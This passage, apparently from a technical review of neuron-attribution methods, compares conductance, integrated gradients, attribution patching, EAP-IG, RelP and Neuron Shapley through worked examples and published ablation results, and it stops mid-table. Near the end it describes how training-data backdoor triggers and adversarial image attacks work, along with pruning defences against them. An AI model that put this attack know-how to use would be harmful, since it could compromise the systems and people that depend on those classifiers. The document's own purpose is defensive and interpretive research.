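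The inputs have disappeared from the formula. What remains is integrated gradients applied to the hidden layer, along whatever route its activations take as the input changes. That route usually bends even though the input's route is straight, because units switch on and off at different points. Shrikumar and colleagues call this version neuron integrated gradients. With n steps and x⁽ᵏ⁾ = x′ + (k/n)(x − x′), one computes it as

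Cond(y) ≈ Σₖ ∂F(x⁽ᵏ⁾)/∂y × [ y(x⁽ᵏ⁾) − y(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾) ], for k = 1 to n.

Each step requires only one forward pass for the activations and one backward pass for the gradients of every unit in every layer. Fifty steps take 51 forward passes and 50 backward passes, whether the network has three units or 17,216. These scores are for a single input, so an overall ranking of the network's units requires averaging over many inputs.

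Unlike Shapley sampling, the method requires an output F that changes smoothly enough to have a useful gradient. Accuracy has a gradient of zero nearly everywhere, because a tiny change in an activation almost never changes the network's answer. Users of gradient-path scores therefore work with the loss or the network's score for one class.

Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate saturation in a hidden unit with a network that doubles its input, y = 2x, and then caps the result at 1, z = min(y, 1). (They print max instead of min, but they describe the output as saturated at 1, which is true only of min.) The baseline is x = 0 and the input is x = 1, so y ends at 2, well past the cap. The gradient there is zero, and so is gradient times activation, although the output depends entirely on y. Five steps of the sum give:

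| Step | x | y | Gradient of z with respect to y | Change in y | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The total is 0.8. With 25 steps it is 0.96, and the exact integral is 1. We can use completeness to check whether there are enough steps, because the output rose by 1 and any shortfall in the total is numerical error.

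Gradient times activation can also be too high. Suppose y = x and the output is ReLU(y − 1), which stays at zero until y passes 1. For an input of 1.1 and a baseline of 0, the output is only 0.1, but the gradient is 1 and the activation is 1.1, so the score is 1.1, while conductance gives 0.1. Dhamdhere and colleagues use an input just below 1, where the gradient is zero, but the example works for an input just above 1.

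### Internal influence and the missing factor

Shortly before conductance, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, proposed a simpler score called internal influence. It is the average gradient of the output with respect to a unit, taken over any chosen distribution of inputs, such as all images of one class. If the distribution is the straight line from a baseline to an input, the formula becomes

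Influence(y) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y dα.

This is conductance without the factor dy/dα. It measures how sensitive the output is to the unit, but not how much or in which direction the unit's activation changed.

Leaving out the factor dy/dα can reverse the sign of a unit's score. Suppose a hidden unit computes y = −x and the output equals y. When x goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1. The gradient of the output with respect to y is 1 throughout, so internal influence is +1, even though the only unit in the layer has lowered the output. Conductance includes dy/dα, which is −1, so it gives the correct score of −1.

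Internal influence can still be useful for choosing units. Leino and colleagues took a layer of 4,096 neurons in the image classifier VGG16, kept the neurons with the largest positive and negative influence on one class, and silenced the others. Reduced this way, the network recognised 71% of chainsaws and 92% of bonnets, compared with 14% and 62% for the full network. Choosing neurons by average activation gave 21% and 77%. The gains over the full network are probably overstated, because Leino and colleagues chose the number of neurons to keep that gave the highest recognition rate. But they did this for both rankings, so the comparison between influence and activation is fairer.

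### Testing conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared four scores on an Inception image classifier with 5,484 filters in the layers they studied. For each of 100 ImageNet images, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance, ablated each one separately by setting its output to zero, and recorded the drop in the network's score for its predicted label. They then correlated these drops with the conductances, and repeated the process for the other three scores. They ran a similar test with 100 sentences on a 256-filter network that classifies the sentiment of film reviews.

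| Score | Correlation with single ablation, images | Correlation with single ablation, reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

The negative figure for internal influence shows that the sign problem occurs in real networks. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute it to the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the network's input. These numbers are mostly negative, and internal influence leaves them out. The image figures are less precise than they look, because each correlation covers only ten filters per image, and those ten filters differed between scores.

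Gradient times activation beat conductance in both networks, but the test favours it. Ablating one unit changes its activation from y to 0 and leaves all the other units at their actual values. A straight-line estimate of the resulting drop is

F(with y) − F(with 0) ≈ y × ∂F/∂y,

which is gradient times activation. A correlation of 0.99 therefore means mainly that the review network is close to linear in each filter taken separately. Conductance instead uses gradients from points on the route where all the units are away from their final values together, so it estimates something other than the effect of a single ablation.

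The difference matters most when units can substitute for each other. Suppose two units each have an activation of 1 and the network caps their sum at 1. Removing either one changes nothing, and the gradient is zero for both, so gradient times activation predicts single ablation perfectly. But removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. Conductance gives each unit 1/2, which is also its Shapley value here. That score counts as an error in this test because the standard is single ablation, which misses the effect of removing both units.

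Dhamdhere and colleagues also ablated several filters together. Ablating the filters with the highest conductance changed the network's predicted label after 3.7 filters on average. Only 3 of the 100 images needed more than ten filters, and none needed more than 16. Ablating the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the label for only 5 images. This is strong evidence for conductance over internal influence, but Dhamdhere and colleagues give no matching figure for gradient times activation, conductance's closest competitor.

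Their last test avoids ablation altogether. They chose four sets of five ImageNet labels, one of dog breeds, one of water vessels and two at random, with about 30 training images and 20 test images per label. For each score, they picked the filters with the highest total for any label and trained a simple linear classifier on those filters alone. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Over the four sets, the classifiers had these accuracies:

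| Score used to pick filters | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 68.85% | 81.58% | 85.99% | 87.79% |
| Gradient times activation | 56.94% | 76.01% | 79.74% | 84.39% |
| Internal influence | 48.50% | 62.23% | 71.37% | 72.50% |
| Activation | 46.52% | 48.51% | 55.81% | 60.45% |

The published percentages for the water vessels are consistent with a test set of 82 images. If the other sets are about as large, there are about 330 test images in total, and an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about two points. The lead of 3.4 points over gradient times activation at 20 filters could then easily be due to chance, but the lead of 12 points at five filters is harder to explain that way. The test measures whether a filter's activation helps to identify a class. A filter's activation can do that even if the original network doesn't rely on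 the filter, so this result can't be used to predict the effect of removing it.

### A faster substitute

DeepLIFT, an older method, compares the network at the baseline and at the actual input without using any points in between. In its basic form, it replaces the gradient of each non-linear function with the slope of the straight line between the function's two values. In the capped network, y goes from 0 to 2 and z from 0 to 1, so the slope is 1/2. DeepLIFT multiplies this slope by the change in y to get 1, the same as conductance, in a single backward calculation.

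DeepLIFT's slopes don't obey the chain rule when functions have several inputs. Two networks that give identical outputs for every input can therefore get different DeepLIFT scores if they compute those outputs differently. Sundararajan and colleagues regard this as a basic flaw. Conductance depends on how a unit's activation changes and on how the output depends on the unit's layer, but not on how the later layers compute that output.

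Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT against conductance on a network that classifies handwritten digits. In each of its two convolutional layers, they took the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from their values for a black image. They set these neurons to their black-image values all at once and compared the change in the output with the sum of the neurons' scores. DeepLIFT's default version was faster than conductance, and its average error was 8% lower in the first layer and 43% lower in the second.

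The improvement seems to come from an extra rule for fully connected layers, which handles positive and negative changes separately, since the basic version did about as well as conductance. More surprisingly, a single gradient multiplied by the difference in activation also did about as well, with an average error of 255.3 in the second layer, compared with 255.5 for conductance. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 100 didn't improve conductance. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalising from this, because saturation can make a single gradient much worse in other networks. But it shows that averaging along a path is not always worth the extra passes, even when many neurons are removed together.

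### Replacing the baseline with another prompt

Text has no obvious equivalent of a black image to use as a baseline. Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2024) had to choose one in *Which Neurons Matter in IR?*, where they applied neuron integrated gradients to MonoBERT, a language model that judges whether a passage is relevant to a search query. A neutral baseline should make the model give "relevant" and "not relevant" equal probabilities. They tried several baselines on 1,000 examples and measured the average gap between the two probabilities, which was 1 for the original text. The gap was 0.67 when they set every word's embedding to zero and 0.21 when they replaced every word with the filler that pads short texts. They chose the filler, although it isn't quite neutral. They then summed each neuron's scores over all the words in a text and averaged the sums over many examples.

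Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced, avoids the search for a neutral text by comparing two similar prompts. It estimates the result of activation patching, a form of ablation that replaces a unit's activation on one prompt with its activation on another. If a(x) is the activation on the original prompt, a(x′) the activation on the alternative prompt and L the measure of the model's behaviour, the estimate is

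(a(x′) − a(x)) × ∂L(x)/∂a.

Attribution patching is gradient times activation with the other prompt's activation as the baseline instead of zero, and it has the same problem with saturation. When a unit's output is a vector, as with an attention head, the score is the dot product of the gradient and the difference between the two prompts' activations. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the score of every unit.

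Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used it to score every neuron in the feed-forward layers of six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The top 0.1% contained between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons per model, which implies that each model had about 1.3 to 2.5 million neurons to score. In one task, the original prompt is "The keys on the table", which should continue with "are", and the alternative is "The key on the table", which should continue with "is". A neuron scores high only if its activation differs between "keys" and "key" and the choice of verb is sensitive to that activation. Han and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, a(x) − a(x′), so that a positive score means the original activation supports the correct answer.

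### Averaging the gradient between two prompts

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed saturation by combining attribution patching with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, was designed to score connections between units, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* applies it to the units themselves, including single neurons. It keeps the difference in activation and replaces the single gradient with an average over m blends of the two prompts:

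(a(x′) − a(x)) × (1/m) Σₖ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′))/∂a, for k = 1 to m.

Here z and z′ are the word embeddings of the original and alternative prompts. The formula blends the embeddings because the text itself can't be blended. With m = 1, the formula reduces to attribution patching.

Averaging also allows a wider choice of L. A natural choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the original ones. On the original prompt, this divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero and attribution patching gives every unit a score of zero. Averaging over the blended prompts avoids this problem because the gradient there is generally not zero.

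Hanna and colleagues used five steps, far fewer than the 20 to 300 recommended for integrated gradients, and found that three were enough on the tasks where they varied the number. They suggest this is because two similar prompts are closer together than a photograph and a black image. Averaging the gradients at just the two prompts, with no blends between them, worked about as well on five of six tasks, so most of the benefit seems to come from using a gradient somewhere other than the original prompt.

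EAP-IG and conductance can give different scores. Conductance multiplies each gradient by the change in activation during that step, while EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change. The two agree if the activation changes at a constant rate, which isn't true of a neuron that switches on partway along the path. For example, let y = ReLU(2x − 1) and let the output be y capped at 1/2. As x goes from 0 to 1, y stays at 0 for the first half of the path and then rises to 1, reaching the cap three-quarters of the way along. The output rises by 1/2, so conductance is 1/2. The average gradient is 3/4 and the total change in y is 1, so with many steps EAP-IG gives 3/4. The excess comes from the first half of the path, where the gradient is 1 but y isn't changing. EAP-IG scores therefore may not add up to the change in the output. Multiplying by the change in activation still corrects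 the sign error of internal influence in the earlier example.

### Changing the backward pass

Relevance patching, or RelP, takes a different approach. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the two forward passes and one backward pass of attribution patching but replace the gradient with a coefficient ρ:

(a(x′) − a(x)) × ρ.

The coefficient comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that divides the output among the units of each layer in turn and tries to keep the total constant. In practice, one runs the model normally and then changes the backward pass with a few rules:

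- For a smooth activation function σ(u), use the ratio σ(u)/u instead of the slope at u.
- In normalisation layers, which divide activations by their spread, treat the divisor as a constant.
- In attention heads, treat the weights that determine where the head looks as constants.
- Where the model multiplies two activations together, halve the gradient to each, since both would otherwise get full credit for the product.
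- In linear layers, the simplest option is to keep the ordinary gradient.

The ratio σ(u)/u is the slope of a straight line from zero, so for a single function it matches basic DeepLIFT with a baseline of zero. In the capped network at y = 2, the ratio is 1/2, so the estimated change from replacing y with 0 is −1, which is correct. But attribution patching rarely replaces an activation with zero. If the other prompt's activation is 1.5, the output stays at the cap and the true change is zero. The ordinary gradient correctly gives zero, but the ratio gives −0.25. RelP is more robust to saturation than the ordinary gradient when the change in activation is large, but it can be worse when the change is small.

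Holding attention weights constant also has a drawback, because the score then omits a unit's effect on which positions a later head attends to. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found smaller improvements over attribution patching for attention outputs than for other parts of the model, and suggest choosing the rules for attention more carefully. The rules also have to suit the model's architecture, while an ordinary gradient works for any differentiable network.

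EAP-IG and RelP often disagree. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports an average rank correlation of only 0.36 between their scores for attention heads and feed-forward blocks on the same example. Their different backward passes may not be the only reason, because the comparison computed RelP's coefficients on the alternative prompt but averaged EAP-IG's gradients over blends of the two prompts.

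## When the two kinds of score agree and when they differ

Sampled Shapley values and gradient-path scores both grew out of the economic problem of how to share a cost. Suppose several towns build one water plant, whose cost depends on all of their demands together. The Shapley-Shubik rule raises the demands from zero to full size one town at a time, charges each town the extra cost at its turn, and averages the charges over every order of towns. The Aumann-Shapley rule raises all the demands together in small proportional steps and charges each town for the cost of its own steps.

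In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) connect these rules to machine learning. Integrated gradients generalises Aumann-Shapley, and a method they call baseline Shapley generalises Shapley-Shubik. In baseline Shapley, V(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest have baseline values. Neuron Shapley applies the same rule to units, with the ablated activations as the baseline.

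If each of three units has a strength between 0 (ablated) and 1 (its actual activation), every combination of strengths is a point in a cube. The Shapley value averages over the six shortest paths along the cube's edges from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), while integrated gradients uses the diagonal between the same corners. Sundararajan and Najmi split each input's change into many small steps and treat every step as a separate player. As the steps shrink, the paths produced by random orderings of the steps concentrate near the diagonal, and for a smooth function the Shapley values approach the integrated gradients.

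When Shapley values are computed by switching each input from its baseline to its actual value in one step, they can be quite different from gradient-path scores. For example, if the output is the smaller of two numbers, with baselines of 0 and actual values of 5 and 1, it rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients assigns the whole increase to the second number, which is always the smaller one along the straight path from the baseline. Baseline Shapley gives each number 1/2, because the output stays at 0 until both are present. Sundararajan and Najmi print 2.5 and −1.5 for baseline Shapley, which doesn't follow from their definition. They also compare the methods on the cube of the sum of the same two numbers, which is 216. Integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, in the same 5:1 ratio as the numbers, and baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46.

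### The multilinear extension

In 1972 the game theorist Guillermo Owen found a function for which the diagonal gives the Shapley value exactly. Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, restate his result. Let xⱼ be the probability that unit j is intact, independently of the others. The multilinear extension of V is the expected performance:

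f(x) = Σ [ Π xⱼ (over j in S) × Π (1 − xⱼ) (over j not in S) ] × V(S),

where the sum runs over all sets S. When every probability is 0 or 1, f is just V(S). Owen's theorem is that

φᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (t, t, …, t) dt.

The derivative inside the integral is the expected marginal contribution of unit i when each other unit is independently intact with probability t. The other intact units form a particular set S of size s with probability tˢ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ. Integrating this from 0 to 1 gives s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, the weight of S in the Shapley formula. The same result follows without evaluating the integral if each unit arrives independently at a uniformly random time between 0 and 1. All orders of arrival are then equally likely, and when a unit arrives at time t, each of the others is already present with probability t.

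At t = 1 all the other units are intact, so the derivative is the leave-one-out score. Leave-one-out is therefore the counterpart of a single gradient at the actual input, and it misses backups for much the same reason that a single gradient misses saturation. Inception-v3 fails once about a tenth of its filters are removed, so the derivative would be close to zero until t reached roughly 0.9.

The theorem doesn't make Shapley values easier to compute exactly, because f contains V(S) for all 2ⁿ sets. Liu and colleagues instead sample sets at 11 or 21 values of t. The theorem also doesn't imply that integrated gradients on a real network gives Shapley values. The multilinear extension averages the results of many ablations, and running the network with its activations at half strength may give a quite different output.

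### The same ablations, different scores

The three-unit network from earlier works only if C and at least one of A and B are intact. Its multilinear extension is c(a + b − ab), where a, b and c are the strengths of the units. On the diagonal all three equal t, so the path integrals are:

- A: ∫ c(1 − b) dt = ∫ t(1 − t) dt = 1/6, and the same for B.
- C: ∫ (a + b − ab) dt = ∫ (2t − t²) dt = 2/3.

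These are the Shapley values. Now suppose that the network instead computes c × min(a + b, 1), so that A and B add up until they reach a cap. With every strength at 0 or 1, the output is the same as before for all eight sets. But on the diagonal the cap applies from t = 1/2 onwards, and after that A and B have a gradient of zero:

- A: ∫ t dt from 0 to 1/2 = 1/8, and the same for B.
- C: ∫ min(2t, 1) dt = 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4.

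The gap comes entirely from intermediate strengths. With all three units at one half, c(a + b − ab) is 0.375 and c × min(a + b, 1) is 0.5. Ablation never sets units to intermediate strengths, so no number of ablation experiments could distinguish the two networks.

Both scores give the same ranking here, but their rankings can differ. Suppose A and B have no effect until they reach three-quarters of their strength, so that ReLU(4a − 3) replaces a and ReLU(4b − 3) replaces b. Both functions still equal 0 at strength 0 and 1 at strength 1.

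| Output of the network | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, all three versions | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Path integral, c(a + b − ab) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Path integral, c × min(a + b, 1) | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/4 |
| Path integral, delayed A and B | 13/32 | 13/32 | 3/16 |

In the delayed version, A and B each score more than twice as much as C, even though ablating C alone destroys the network's output and ablating A or B alone has no effect. A path score can therefore be a misleading predictor of ablation effects even when its integral is computed exactly. It is better at showing how the output builds up between the baseline and the input.

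### Conditions for agreement

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, Sun and Sundararajan (2011) proved that the two cost-sharing rules agree if and only if the function is the sum of a multilinear function and an additive one. A multilinear function can include products of different variables but no squares or higher powers. An additive function is a sum of separate effects, one per variable, each of which can be arbitrarily nonlinear.

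Hama, Mase and Owen (2023), in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, found that the two methods also agree for a product h(z₁)h(z₂)…h(zₖ) that applies the same differentiable function h to each variable, and for any sum of such products, each with its own h. The variables in such a product are interchangeable, so both methods divide its change equally among them, and additivity extends the result to sums.

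This is consistent with "only if", because Sun and Sundararajan require agreement between every pair of start and end points, whereas Hama and colleagues consider only the route from all zeros to all ones. For example, for the function a²b², both methods give each variable 1/2 from (0, 0) to (1, 1). But from (1, 0) to (2, 1), the Shapley-Shubik score of a is 3/2 and its Aumann-Shapley score is 7/6.

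When the variables in a product have unequal powers, the two scores differ even on the standard diagonal path. For a²b, the diagonal path gives 2/3 of the credit to a and 1/3 to b, while the Shapley value gives 1/2 to each. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn discuss an extreme case, x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, where integrated gradients gives the first variable 100 times as much credit as the second. They find this more equitable than an equal split. The equal split seems to me a better description of ablation, since setting either factor to zero makes the product zero.

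 Neither method is in error, because they divide the product by different rules.

How much the two kinds of score differ in practice depends on the model. In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) ranked the inputs of networks trained on house prices and particle collisions, then replaced the inputs in order and measured how fast the prediction changed. KernelSHAP, a Shapley estimator, was best overall, and integrated gradients was nearly as good and much faster. These tests ranked only inputs, and hidden units add a complication.

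The agreement results assume that all the units' activations rise together at a constant rate. Conductance instead varies the network's input, which determines the route the hidden activations take. Suppose a layer has two units, a = x and b = ReLU(2x − 1), and the output is ab. As x goes from 0 to 1, both activations go from 0 to 1, but b starts to rise only at x = 1/2. The output is multilinear in a and b, so a straight route would give each unit its Shapley value of 1/2. On the actual route, the conductance of a is 1/4 and that of b is 3/4. Unit b gets more credit because a is already 1/2 when b starts to rise. The scores are independent of the route only when the output is additive in the layer's units.

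The two methods also need matching baselines to agree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1) as an example. With a baseline of (0, 0), both methods give 1/2 to each input. With a baseline of (1, 0), integrated gradients gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, since only x₂ changes. Neuron Shapley measures each filter against its mean output over many images, while conductance measures it against the filter's output on a black image, so the two can disagree about a filter even without interactions.

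### One total for the network or one for each layer

Conductance scores add up to a separate total in each layer, while Neuron Shapley scores share one total across all the units, so the two are on different scales. In a chain of ten layers with one unit each, where the output rises from 0 to 1 and removing any unit returns it to 0, every unit has a conductance of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/10.

When a ranking mixes layers, conductance favors units in narrow ones. If one layer has 32 units and another has 2,048, and all information passes through both, the average conductance per unit is 64 times higher in the narrow layer. Shapley values don't have this built-in bias, but they do depend on how many units are essential. Adding an eleventh essential unit to a chain of ten lowers every score from 1/10 to 1/11, although the original ten are just as necessary as before.

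Ghorbani and Zou argue that gradient methods capture interactions only between neurons in nearby layers and lack the fairness properties of the Shapley value. The claim about layers is too strong, since the gradient passes back through every later layer, but conductance does not measure the effect of removing an early-layer unit and a late-layer unit together. On fairness, a reviewer of their paper replied that conductance also satisfies the null player, symmetry and additivity properties. This is compatible with the uniqueness of the Shapley value, which applies only to scores computed from V(S). Conductance also uses values between the corners of the cube, and as Sundararajan and Najmi note, infinitely many methods satisfy the standard properties once intermediate values count.

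### Moving the input or switching units off

Changing the input keeps the activations consistent with each other, because the network computes them all from a single image. Ablation can produce combinations of activations that no image would cause, and part of the damage may come from these unusual combinations, as Li and Janson found with zero ablation in GPT-2 small.

If varying the inputs doesn't change a hidden unit's activation, its conductance is zero, which Dhamdhere and colleagues list as a desirable property. But later layers may still rely on the unit's constant output. Shapley values based on zero ablation would then give the unit credit, while those based on mean ablation would not.

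Shapley sampling also needs no gradient, so Ghorbani and Zou could use it to look for filters that make Inception-v3 vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image that cause a wrong answer. Their V was the attacker's success rate minus the accuracy on clean images. The scores had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with those for ordinary accuracy. Someone using conductance would have to replace this V with a smooth substitute, and the ranking would depend partly on how good the substitute was.

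### What an average does to interactions

Ghorbani and Zou present accounting for interactions as a main advantage of their method. The Shapley value does include every interaction, but only as part of a sum. Multiplying out the three-unit network's formula shows how:

c(a + b − ab) = ac + bc − abc.

Each term is an interaction, and the Shapley value divides it equally among its members, as Hama and colleagues explain. A gets half of ac and a third of −abc, or 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. C gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3. A network with no interactions, whose output is a/6 + b/6 + 2c/3, has the same three scores. Ablating both A and B leaves that network with 2/3 of its performance but leaves the original with none, so the scores alone aren't enough to predict the effect of ablating several units together.

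Shapley values can even fail to show an interaction. Ghorbani and Zou describe two neurons that help only when both are present or both are absent, and do harm when just one is present, as a case their formula takes into account. Suppose V is 1 when the neurons are both present or both absent, and 0 otherwise. Starting with both removed, restoring the first neuron lowers V by 1, and restoring the second raises it by 1. Each neuron is restored first in half of the orders, so both have a Shapley value of exactly 0, the same as a dead neuron. Each has a leave-one-out score of 1, because removing either one from the intact network lowers V from 1 to 0.

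Rankings run into trouble with interactions too. Consider a network with

V = 0.6 × (A or B) + 0.4 × D,

where "A or B" is 1 if at least one of the two is intact. A and B share 0.6 equally, so the Shapley values are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The top two units are D and either A or B. Removing D and A lowers performance by 0.4, because B still covers for A. Removing A and B lowers it by 0.6. Gradient-path scores do no better here. On the diagonal, they are also 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, whether the network combines A and B as a + b − ab or as min(a + b, 1).

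Defenders of Shapley scores can reply that every method that gives each unit a single number has this limit, and the example shows that they are right. Removing D does more damage than removing any other single unit, but the most damaging pair to remove is A and B. A ranking that puts D first can't have A and B as its top two, so no ranking is correct for both. The problem also arises without ablation. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) describes two binary neurons that each carry no information about an image's class but together determine it.

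Hama and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the order in which to restore units. In their three-variable example, the individual effects are 3, 2 and 1, and the first two variables overlap. If the overlap is 1.5, the Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Restoring the variables in that order gives totals of 3, 3.5 and 4.5. Swapping the last two gives 3, 4 and 4.5, which is better at the second step and equal at the others. They regard neither measure as wrong, since a Shapley value averages a variable's effect over all the contexts in which it might return, while a restoration curve uses only one. They also prove that the Shapley order is best when the output is an increasing function of an additive model, as in logistic regression. Integrated gradients gives the same order if that function is differentiable.

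Scoring pairs of neurons would reveal some of what single-neuron scores miss. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) notes that the multilinear extension contains the interactions as well as the Shapley values, and that averaging its mixed derivatives gives a broad class of interaction scores. In the network with D, the mixed derivative is −0.6 for A and B, which identifies them as substitutes, and zero for any pair that includes D. For the two neurons that have to match, it is +2, although both have a Shapley value of 0. But Inception-v3 has about 148 million pairs of filters, and detecting a unit with two backups requires scoring groups of at least three. Methods that search for interactions explicitly, such as Gong and colleagues' co-ablation of attention heads, therefore have to limit which combinations they test.

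## Which scores find the units a network depends on

No ranking can predict the effects of ablation correctly for every group of units, but some are much more accurate than others. Researchers test rankings in three main ways. They remove the highest-ranked units and measure how quickly the network fails, remove the lowest-ranked units and measure how well it holds up, or remove random sets of units and compare the damage with the sum of the units' scores.

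### Thirty filters out of 17,216

Ghorbani and Zou split ImageNet's 50,000 validation images in half. They computed Shapley values for the filters of Inception-v3 on one half, then removed the filters with the highest values and measured accuracy on the other. The intact network classified 74% of the images correctly. Accuracy fell to 38% without the top 10 filters and to 8% without the top 20. Without the top 30, less than 0.2% of all its filters, the network did no better than guessing among the 1,000 classes. Removing 20 random filters had no effect.

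These results resolve part of the doubt about the sampling. The confidence bound could not justify the ranking after 3,000 orderings, but the top filters have effects far above the noise. The first ten removals lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points each. The network stops working after a tenth of the filters in each ordering are removed, so a filter that lowers accuracy by 3.6 points whenever it is removed from a working network has a Shapley value of about 0.0036. That is still more than 80 times the average score. The test does not check the order of the thousands of lower-ranked filters. The random control is also a weak comparison, because 20 random filters will rarely include an important one.

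More of the top 100 filters are in the early layers than in the late ones. The early filters respond to simple features, such as vertical stripes or black-and-white contrast, which the later layers build on.

How many units a network depends on is partly a result of its training. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second SqueezeNet with dropout, which switches off random filters during training so that the network learns not to rely on any one of them. The dropout network classified 95.0% of faces correctly, compared with 98.0% for the original. It withstood the loss of its top filters better than the original did, but removing the top 30 still destroyed its performance. When filters were removed from the lowest-ranked up, it could lose almost half of them with little damage.

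Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, found a similar effect in small networks that use 200 hidden neurons to classify handwritten digits. When they penalised large weights during training, removing the 40 neurons with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the other 160 did not reduce it. Without the penalty, removing the top 40 reduced accuracy only to about 50%. A ranking can therefore look better or worse depending on the network it is tested on, so a fair comparison of two scores has to use the same network.

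### Filters for one class, one group or one attack

The value function V can measure something narrower than overall accuracy. To find filters specific to one class, Ghorbani and Zou set V to the share of that class's images that Inception-v3 recognised. They scored the filters on 25 images of the class and tested the result on 25 others. They excluded the 20% of filters with the highest scores for overall accuracy, so that the list would not fill up with filters that every class needs.

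In the reported results for carousels, zebras, police vans and dumbbells, removing the top 40 of the remaining filters for a class sharply reduced recognition of that class and left overall accuracy intact. One zebra filter responded to diagonal stripes. One dumbbell filter responded to dumbbell shapes, and another to people with visible arms, who often appear in photographs of dumbbells.

Ghorbani and Zou found that removing the filters with the highest Shapley values generally did more damage than removing the same number ranked highest by leave-one-out score, weight size or activation strength. The leave-one-out comparison is the most interesting, because that score uses the same V and the same ablation as the Shapley value. It may have done worse because V was measured on only 25 images and so moves in steps of four percentage points. Removing one filter usually changes none of the 25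 answers, so most leave-one-out scores are exactly zero and can't be used to order the filters. Shapley sampling measures each filter in many contexts, some of which put an image close to the point where its label changes. It can therefore separate filters that leave-one-out ties, even in a network without any backups.

A Shapley value can also be negative, which identifies units that harm performance. Ghorbani and Zou used this to repair the SqueezeNet that classifies faces as male or female. They set V to its accuracy on PPB, a collection of photographs that represents Black and white men and women equally, and removed the filters with the most negative values. Accuracy on Black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%, and average accuracy on PPB rose from 84.9% to 91.7%. Accuracy on the original set of celebrity faces fell slightly. They scored the filters on half of the PPB images and measured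 the improvement on the other half, so the gain extends to faces that were not used to choose the filters.

Ancona and colleagues tested a more extreme case by removing harmful units from untrained networks. Each network had two hidden layers of 2,048 neurons with random weights. They removed every neuron with a negative Shapley value, which meant that its random weights happened to interfere with the task. The best of the resulting networks classified 50.01% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

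In their adversarial test, Ghorbani and Zou altered each image to make Inception-v3 give a randomly chosen wrong label, changing no pixel by more than 16 of 255 brightness levels. The attack succeeded almost every time. After they removed the 16 filters with the highest vulnerability scores, the attack succeeded on 0.1% of images, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 74% to 67%.

This defence is much weaker than it looks from the figures. As Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge, an attacker who knows which filters are missing can design a new attack that works on the modified network. They also tried altered images made with other networks, whose success rate fell by 37% on average. They called this second test a "black-box attack", but a reviewer of their paper pointed out that the term normally describes an attacker who can send images to the network and see its answers, and that they had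 apparently not run such an attack. The 16 filters are therefore the ones that one set of altered images depends on, and other altered images may work just as well without them.

*Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation* (Guan, Tu and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to backdoors. An attacker creates a backdoor by adding a small trigger, such as a coloured square, to some training images, so that the trained network gives the attacker's chosen label whenever the trigger appears. Guan and colleagues reconstructed the trigger, set V to the trigger's success rate and removed about 1% of the neurons. On a traffic-sign network, with one clean image per class, this reduced the trigger's success rate to 0.4% and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. They also fine-tuned the network on those images after pruning, so the removals may not account for the whole improvement.

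Guan and colleagues' scores differ slightly from Shapley values. Once the success rate drops below a threshold, they discard the remaining samples in an ordering, whereas TMAB-Shapley records them as zero. In later orderings, they also tend to remove the highest-scoring neurons first. Both changes concentrate the measurements on the top neurons while the backdoor still works, which helps in finding the few neurons responsible. However, they also change the combinations of neurons over which the scores are averaged.

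### Shapley values against conductance

Ghorbani and Zou also ran conductance, which they describe as the best gradient-based method at the time, on several of these tasks, using 50 steps along the path for each image. Shapley values did better on each of those tasks.

| Test | Neuron Shapley | Conductance | Images used for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
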